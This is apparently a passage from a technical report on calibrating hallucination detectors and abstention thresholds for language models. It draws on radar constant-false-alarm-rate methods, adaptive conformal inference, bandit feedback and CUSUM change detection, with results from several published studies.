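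HalluScan contains a similar reversal. Before any correction, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.30 on ARC-Challenge, so right answers tended to have higher scores than wrong ones. Cherif reversed the score on all three datasets, but on TruthfulQA the reversed score had an AUROC of 0.45, so the original direction was better there. The ARC-Challenge figure is based on the same five errors as before, so it isn't strong evidence.

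Probes on larger models can also fail on kinds of data they weren't trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were nearly perfect within each dataset, and those for five types of truth worked on one another's data. But a probe trained on a form of lying in which the expected answer was inverted had an AUROC of about 0.28 on those five types. Probes trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so the model contained the information that the narrowly trained probe had missed. Transfer between ordinary truths and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was substantially better in base models than in chat models, which suggests that the later stages of training can harm a detector's ability to generalize as well as its calibration.

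### Scores that do carry over

Other detectors have held up much better. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 25,000 answers in which another model had used web search to mark invented names, dates and citations. The next table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B with their stronger probe, which is trained together with small additions to the model's weights. The training data contained no examples from HealthBench (medical questions) or MATH.

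| Test set | AUROC | Detection rate at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench | 0.91 | 71% |
| MATH | 0.88 | 65% |

A probe trained on one model's answers also worked on other models' answers, where its AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on the original model. Training only on short trivia answers left the probes about 0.10 AUROC behind on long texts.

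Rathmayr and colleagues found that removing any one of the six answering models from the training data lowered their detector's AUROC by at most about 0.02. Results across datasets were mixed. When trained only on RAGTruth, the detector reached 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering from HaluEval, but only 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries.

Dubanowska and colleagues' detectors failed on this same training set, so part of that failure may be due to how they were built. Rathmayr and colleagues average the activations over the whole answer and limit the number of free parameters. Without such a limit, one of their classifiers reached 0.9995 on its training data and about 0.80 on test data. The broad training set probably helped Obeso and colleagues too. Errors in different subjects seem to share something inside a model, but a probe trained on a narrow dataset seems to learn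 easier cues first.

Attention scores, which measure how strongly a model draws on earlier parts of the text as it reads an answer, are a third candidate. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, fitted several published methods on each of six datasets and tested them on all six. Two of them, RAUQ and INTRYGUE, lost at most 0.01 AUROC on average when tested on datasets other than the one used for fitting. Lookback Lens, which reads selected parts of the model, lost 0.15 and fell to chance level.

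The small average loss is less reassuring than it sounds, because each dataset is used for both fitting and testing, so differences in difficulty cancel out. An operator only goes from the fitting data to the data met in use. INTRYGUE fitted on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.89 there, 0.92 on HaluEval, 0.55 on PubMedQA (biomedical questions) and 0.41 on DROP, which asks for reasoning over paragraphs. RAUQ needs no fitting and still ranged from 0.52 to 0.85. No method exceeded 0.53 on FinanceBench. The choice of fitting dataset hardly matters, but how well these methods separate right from wrong answers still depends on the subject.

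The right threshold can change from one dataset to another even when AUROC is stable. Obeso and colleagues computed their detection rates with a threshold chosen on each test set to give exactly 10% false alarms. Rathmayr and colleagues reported only AUROC for the move to HaluEval because the default threshold was even further off there. Moon's recalibrated threshold let through too many wrong answers when it was moved from TriviaQA to PopQA. An operator who applies a good probe to a new subject still needs graded answers from that subject to set the threshold.

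### When the errors respond to the system

In a radar scene, only an opponent who jams the radar reacts to the threshold, whereas a language model's errors can change with almost any part of the system, as they did with the temperature in Cacioli's experiment.

A detector can also change the model's error rates. Obeso and colleagues' stronger probe alters the model it monitors, and when training did little to limit the changes, some versions of the model began to express uncertainty more often. That may be welcome, but error rates measured on the original model no longer apply. A penalty on changes in the model's output kept its answers nearly the same, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.89 on Llama 3.1 8B.

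Earlier turns of a conversation can also change the scores. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) measured three models' stated confidence over five turns. Confidence fell significantly in Claude Sonnet 4.6, barely moved in Gemini 3.1 Pro and rose in GPT-5.2 by an amount that could be chance, although it was expected to rise in all three. Calibration error rose significantly in two of them. A threshold set on first replies may therefore be too high or too low by the fifth, depending on the model.

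Recalibration does not always help with such effects. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studied models that answer in rounds and tend to conform from one round to the next. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that should include the right one at a chosen rate. With thresholds from the first round, the rate fell well below the target in later rounds. Giving each model its own threshold mostly solved the problem at a target of 95%, where Qwen reached about 90% and Mistral 88%. At a target of 90%, Llama still dropped to about 72%. The first-round data could not show how the models would behave after they had started to conform.

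Users also react to abstentions. Suppose they reword a question each time the system abstains, making up to three attempts in all. Suppose too that rewording doesn't change whether the model's answer is right, and that each attempt gets an independent score. In the two-normal example, the system withholds 59% of wrong answers on each attempt, but 80% of wrong answers get through within three attempts, raising selective risk from 16.5% to 26%. Because the system abstains more often when the model is wrong, the model's answer would be wrong for 72% of the questions asked a second time.

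The false alarm rate per attempt is still 10%, so testing on fresh right answers would not reveal the problem. The operator has to count by question instead of by attempt. If the system can recognise a reworded question, it could keep the highest score that any version has received, which would bring the miss rate back to 41%.

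## Adapting thresholds and detecting changes over time

Resetting the threshold using newly collected correct answers corrects for a shift in the scores, but only after someone notices it. Two other kinds of method run continuously. One adjusts the threshold slightly after every graded answer. The other keeps the threshold fixed and raises an alarm when the distribution of the incoming data changes.

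### Moving the threshold after every answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced the fixed error rate of conformal calibration with one that moves. They designed the method for sets of possible answers, where an error means that the set leaves out the true one. For abstention, the corresponding error is a false alarm. Let α be the intended false alarm rate and α_t the rate at which the system currently sets its threshold, using the old calibration scores. After each right answer, the system updates

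α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if it withheld the answer and 0 if it gave it. The step size γ determines how far one answer moves the rate. A false alarm lowers α_t, and a lower α_t means a higher threshold.

This example uses the same two normal distributions as the rest of the report, with α = 10% and γ = 0.005, the step size in Gibbs and Candès's experiments. The threshold starts at 1.28. A false alarm lowers α_t to 9.55% and raises the threshold to 1.31. A second lowers α_t to 9.10% and raises the threshold to 1.33. If the system then gives a right answer, α_t rises to 9.15%. One false alarm therefore offsets nine right answers given, so the false alarm rate settles at a tenth of all right answers.

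If all scores rise by 0.5, the false alarm rate jumps to 22%, and α_t has to fall to 3.7% to bring the rate back to 10%. On average, it takes about 190 graded right answers to get it down to 12%. A step size ten times larger would need only about 19, but three false alarms in a row would push α_t from 10% to below zero, and the system would answer everything. Gibbs and Candès derive a bound that implies larger steps are better when conditions change faster, but an operator rarely knows how fast they will change.

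The method comes with a guarantee that does not need exchangeability. Adding up T updates gives

α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ × (αT − number of false alarms).

α_t cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the system withholds nothing, so no false alarm can occur and α_t rises again. Above 1 it withholds everything, and α_t falls. The false alarm rate over T right answers therefore differs from α by at most

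(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With the values above, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 right answers and 1.8 points after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of questions, even one an opponent has chosen. But even a score unrelated to correctness would satisfy it.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily share prices, predicting a range meant to contain the next day's volatility 90% of the time. With a fixed rate, the ranges failed far more often than intended in some periods, such as for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's success rate varied only as much as expected from chance. They show results for four of 12 shares, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version worked on all 12. When they used a score that did not account for the current level of volatility, even the adaptive version's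 success rate swung widely around 90%, so adjusting the threshold does not make up for a badly chosen score.

Like a single recalibration, an adaptive threshold that responds to false alarms does not adjust if errors become more common or wrong answers start to get lower scores.

### Radar clutter maps

The CFAR detectors described so far estimate the noise from a single scan of the scene. A clutter map instead stores a separate estimate for every cell and updates it from scan to scan. Nitzberg (1986), in *Clutter Map CFAR Analysis*, derived the detection probability for the standard version, in which

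new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × latest power.

A typical weight w is 1/8. If the clutter in a cell becomes ten times stronger, the estimate rises on average to 5.4 times its original value after five scans and 9.4 times after 20. When conditions are steady, averaging over past scans works about as well as averaging over a window of neighbouring cells. By the same derivation as for cell averaging, a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 needs a multiplier of 12.3, compared with 12.45 for 16 reference cells.

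Because the map does not use neighbouring cells, coastlines and nearby targets affect it little. But it can miss a target that stays in one cell, because the target's own echo raises the noise estimate there. Suppose the target is 100 times stronger than the noise. After one scan, the estimate rises from 1 to about 13.5, so the next threshold is about 166 times the noise power, which is above the target's average echo.

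Xu, Chen and colleagues reduce this effect in *Research on a Novel Clutter Map Constant False Alarm Rate Detector* (2022) by keeping the strongest echoes out of the estimate and compressing the rest with a power transform. They calculated detection rates for targets 100 times stronger than the noise, with eight cells sharing each estimate. The transform raised the detection rate from 50% to 84% when two such targets had been present for 30 scans, but lowered it from 92% to 89% in plain noise.

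Clutter maps and adaptive conformal inference both update a setting with each new observation. A clutter map uses the measured power, which the radar obtains for every cell on every scan, whether or not it raises an alarm. It assumes a shape for the noise distribution, so with heavy-tailed clutter the false alarm rate could stay too high indefinitely. Adaptive conformal inference uses the errors, so it can correct for a distribution of any shape, but someone has to establish whether each answer was right, including the withheld ones.

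Most experiments in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) combine the two ideas. They set the threshold from the most recent scores, as in a clutter map, while the error feedback continues to adjust α_t.

### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

A deployed chatbot seldom receives the right answer to a question. At best, a user rates the answer it gave. The simplest way to use such ratings would be to lower the threshold after each thumbs down and raise it slightly after each thumbs up. But if a run of bad ratings pushed the threshold so low that the chatbot withheld every answer, it would get no more ratings and the threshold would stay there.

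Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, avoid this trap with a method called ExAUL, which treats the choice of threshold as a bandit problem. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler chooses one of several machines to play and sees only that machine's payout. Here the machines are 1,000 candidate thresholds. The paper's score measures confidence, so the following description reverses it so that high scores still indicate likely errors.

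1. Every threshold has a weight, and all the weights start equal.
2. For each question, the program draws a threshold at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. If the answer's score is below that threshold, the user sees the answer and rates it. Otherwise the system abstains.
4. The program calculates a loss and reduces the weights of the thresholds that would have incurred it.

The loss is 0 for a right answer, λ/(1 + λ) for a wrong one and (1 + λα)/(1 + λ) for an abstention, where α is the target selective risk and λ is the square root of the planned number of questions. With 30,000 planned questions and a target of 10%, the loss is 0.99 for a wrong answer and 0.105 for an abstention.

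The program can update many thresholds from one response, which Lee and colleagues call feedback unlocking. Suppose the score is 0.3 and the program has drawn a threshold of 0.5, so it shows the answer, and the user gives it a thumbs down. Any other threshold above 0.3 would have led to the same answer and rating, so the program can update about 700 of the 1,000 thresholds. If it had drawn 0.2, it would have abstained, as it would have with any threshold up to 0.3. All of those thresholds incur the abstention loss, and the program doesn't need a rating to update them. Each abstention therefore shifts weight towards more permissive thresholds, which keeps the system from getting stuck abstaining.

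The program observes some outcomes less often than others. To correct for this, it divides each loss by the total chance of selecting any of the thresholds it can update, plus a small constant. If the thresholds above 0.3 together had a 25% chance of selection, this would make a rating count about four times as much.

Without unlocking, the theoretical bound on the total loss relative to the best single threshold would be about 32 times as large (√1,000).

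### How close the risk comes to the target

Lee and colleagues prove that the selective risk over T questions exceeds the target by at most roughly

4√(ln H / T) / coverage,

plus smaller terms, where H is the number of thresholds. This holds with high probability even if an opponent picks each question after seeing the system's earlier decisions. With 1,000 thresholds, 95% confidence and a coverage of 60%, the full bound on the excess is about 12 percentage points after 30,000 questions and 1.2 points after 3 million. A target of 10% therefore guarantees a selective risk of only about 22% over the first 30,000 questions.

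In the long run, the method could err towards caution. Under its losses, answering is better than abstaining only if the chance of being wrong is below about 10.6%, which is close to Chow's rule with t = 0.9. In the two-normal example, a model using the best threshold under these losses answers about a third of the questions, with a selective risk near 5%. With a threshold that gives a selective risk of exactly 10%, it would answer 57%.

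The 2026 revision tested ExAUL with GPT-5.4 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions. The score measured how well five sampled answers supported the one given. When a stream of 30,000 questions switched from TriviaQA to Natural Questions halfway through, selective risk rose sharply under a bandit method without unlocking, while ExAUL kept it under control.

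A harder test used streams of 60,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and varied the share from Natural Questions. Mixed streams presented the questions in random order, while switched streams presented all the TriviaQA questions first. The table gives the selective risk at a target of 10%.

| Stream and model | 20% Natural Questions | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
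| Mixed, Llama 3.1 | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| Switched, GPT-5.4 | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| Switched, Llama 3.1 | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

The risk exceeded the target in most streams where the harder questions were the majority. The mix of questions never changed in the first two rows, so a shift in the mix cannot explain the excess risk there. After 60,000 questions, the program was probably still giving too much weight to permissive thresholds.

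Selective risk also differed widely between the two sources, at about 5% to 7% on TriviaQA and 16% to 21% on Natural Questions in every mix. A user who asked only Natural Questions queries would see up to twice the target share of wrong answers. The guarantee allows this because it applies to the average over the whole stream, just as a radar can keep a constant average false alarm rate while raising most of its false alarms along clutter edges.

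### What the feedback leaves out

The guarantee assumes that ratings are truthful. If users notice only half of the wrong answers, a measured selective risk of 10% means a true risk of 20%. In the question-answering tests, a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, rated the answers in place of users. It agreed with human judgments on 92% of about 4,300 answers, so a measured risk of 10% is rather uncertain.

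Real users also choose whether to rate an answer. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and users rate 10% of the wrong answers but only 1% of the right ones. About 34% of the ratings would then be negative, and the system would abstain far more than it should. Ratings are also scarce. If users rated one answer in a hundred, collecting 30,000 ratings would take 3 million answers.

Abstentions leave the largest gap in feedback, because users cannot rate answers they never see. ExAUL can estimate selective risk without these ratings, but it cannot estimate how many right answers it withholds. Adaptive conformal inference cannot control false alarms without grades for withheld answers. An operator could have staff grade a random one in 20 withheld answers and count each false alarm 20 times, but each false alarm would then move the threshold 20 times as far, so the step size would have to be much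 smaller. Gibbs and Candès left open how to handle grades that arrive late or in batches.

### CUSUM and the delay before an alarm

An adaptive threshold adjusts to a change without reporting it, so an operator needs a separate detector to know that a change has occurred. The standard one is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954.

Let f₀ now be the distribution of the observations before the change and f₁ the distribution after it. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out, the detector starts at W₀ = 0 and computes

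Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ))).

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. The log-likelihood ratio is negative on average before the change, which keeps W close to zero, and positive on average afterwards, which makes W climb. Without the reset to zero, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total that evidence of a change would first have to offset.

Suppose an operator grades a random sample of answers to check whether error prevalence has risen from 30% to 60%. Each wrong answer adds ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 to W, and each right answer adds ln(0.4/0.7) = −0.56. If the first five answers are right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong, W takes the values 0, 0.69, 0.13, 0.83 and 1.52.

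Such a detector will eventually raise a false alarm, so a false alarm rate for one decision does not describe it well. Statisticians instead use the average run length, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm when no change occurs. Setting the threshold at ln A guarantees an average run length of at least A. For A = 1,000 the threshold is 6.9, and reaching it from zero takes at least ten wrong answers in a row.

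Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no detector can react much faster than CUSUM. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes this as the first optimality result for the worst case, in which the change comes at the least convenient moment. For large A, the expected delay is at least about

ln A / KL,

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(f₁/f₀) after the change. Each observation contributes this much evidence on average, and the detector has to collect ln A in total. In the grading example, KL is 0.6 × 0.69 − 0.4 × 0.56 ≈ 0.19, so a detector with an average run length of 1,000 needs about 36 graded answers. Raising the run length to a million only doubles the delay. Lorden assumed independent observations, and T. L. Lai extended the theory to dependent ones in 1998, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025).

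### Finding where a hallucination begins

The same theory applies within a single response if each token is an observation and the change is the point where the model starts to make things up. Itkin (2026) studied this in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, using 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents. Human annotators had marked hallucinated passages in 943 of them. Itkin computed 33 features for each token, including the model's token probabilities and whether the source supported the text.

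Itkin estimated the divergence between the features of faithful and hallucinated tokens at 3.5. With an average run length of 100 tokens, the lower bound on the detection delay is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The table compares this bound with the delays of four detectors at the same run length.

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
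| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

A recurrent network reads the tokens in order and carries information forward, so it accumulates evidence much as CUSUM does. The two recurrent detectors caught under a third of the onsets and reacted to those within 11 to 13 tokens. This delay excludes misses, so a detector that catches only the obvious cases will look fast. If each miss counts as a delay lasting to the end of the response, the average delay at this run length is 56 to 66 tokens, or about half of a typical 120-token response.

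The recurrent network with CUSUM caught 19% of changes when the required run length was 50 tokens and 32% when it was 200. A stricter limit on false alarms normally lowers detection. Here it probably raised detection because a false alarm before the onset ends the run, so the detector cannot catch the real change.

Most of the speed came from a better score for each token. Moving from the linear to the nonlinear classifier saved 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to the nonlinear one saved 4.5. The recurrent network's use of earlier text saved another 1.9, though this difference could be due to chance.

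Itkin attributes most of the remaining gap to the score as well. The recurrent network's score accumulated evidence at 0.78 per token instead of 3.5, which alone raises the expected delay from 1.3 to 5.9 tokens. Recalibrating the score cannot help, because multiplying it by a constant multiplies the threshold too. Adding features from five resampled answers did not help either.

The floor of 1.3 tokens is probably too low. Its calculation assumes that successive tokens are independent, although several features average over neighbouring tokens, and it uses a formula meant for very long run lengths when the run length here is only 100 tokens. The floor suggests that the delay could in principle be much shorter, but it is not a good target.

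### False alarms per token and per response

A run length of 100 tokens corresponds to a false alarm rate of 1% per token, which is far too high for a chatbot. If the tokens were independent, 1 − 0.99^120, or 70%, of faithful 120-token responses would set off at least one false alarm. Keeping the rate at 1% per response would require a rate per token of about 0.01/120, or 1 in 12,000. Itkin's scores change slowly from one token to the next, so false alarms would tend to cluster, and the rate per token could be somewhat higher.

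By the formula, this stricter limit raises the theoretical minimum delay from 1.3 to 2.7 tokens. At the recurrent network's actual rate of evidence, the expected delay rises from 5.9 to 12 tokens, before allowing for any misses.

*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the conversion by calibrating on whole responses. The method is meant to stop a reasoning model when its question is missing information. Every 250 tokens, a program counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" and divides by the length of the text so far. For each calibration response to a well-posed question, it records only the highest value. With 99 such responses and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-smallest of these maxima. If a new well-posed question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, its maximum exceeds the threshold with probability at most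 5%, however many checks take place.

This calibration, like a radar's, needs only examples without a target. The list of phrases did require flawed questions, however, because Xie and colleagues extracted it by comparing responses to 400 pairs of well-posed and ill-posed mathematics problems. A drawback of calibrating on the highest value is that it sets a single threshold for the whole response. The count varies most in short texts, so the first checks probably determine the threshold, and later checks may be less sensitive than they could be.

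### Monitoring a stream of questions

The change to detect is usually a rise in the share of wrong answers. The most direct method is to apply CUSUM to a random sample of graded answers, including withheld ones. An operator who grades 20 answers a day would detect a rise from 30% to 60% wrong in about two days, with a false alarm roughly every 50 days. By the formula, detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take about 1,200 graded answers, or two months.

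Detecting small changes also requires an accurate starting point. If the true prevalence had been 33% all along, a detector set to distinguish 30% from 35% would drift upwards and raise an alarm even though nothing had changed. Estimating a prevalence near 30% to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,000 graded answers.

Monitoring without grades relies on other signs of change, such as the share of withheld answers. In the two-normal example, CUSUM on this share could detect a rise in prevalence from 30% to 60% after about 130 questions. But a rise in all the scores increases the share almost as much, so an alarm is a reason to start grading. The operator should decide whether and how to change the threshold only after seeing the grades.

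The most thorough test of such monitoring is *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which used two small Qwen3 models as decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options. Each stream had 200 ordinary questions followed by 200 partly or wholly from a changed source. When all of the last 200 came from the changed source, CUSUM on a learned estimate of the chance of error detected 97% to 100% of switches to a new subject or to questions that often fitted none of the listed options, after an average of 2 to 13 questions. CUSUM on the entropy of the model's probabilities detected only 33% of switches to a new subject with the smaller model and 6% with the larger one.

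None of the confidence signals detected a change in how often each option was correct. A test that compared how often the model chose each option with the usual frequencies detected it in 95% of streams for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one, after about 36 questions. The change did not lower accuracy in the experiment, so even a correct alarm can concern something harmless. Free-form answers have no fixed options to count, so an operator would first have to sort the questions or answers into categories.

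The option-frequency test raised false alarms in three of 50 unchanged streams for one model and five of 50 for the other. These rates of 6% and 10% are above the test's limit of 5%, but with so few streams the excess may be chance. For a service that runs for months, the average run length, meaning the average number of questions before a false alarm, would be a more useful measure than the share of 400-question streams with a false alarm.

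Saeed and colleagues also tested automatically switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm, with a target selective risk of 10%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects that the models often got confidently wrong, the share of streams that exceeded the target fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one. But on customer requests, half of which matched none of the specific options, the smaller model's coverage fell from 14% to 5%. The share of its streams above the target rose from 20% to 38%, because the remaining answers were no more accurate than those the system had stopped giving.
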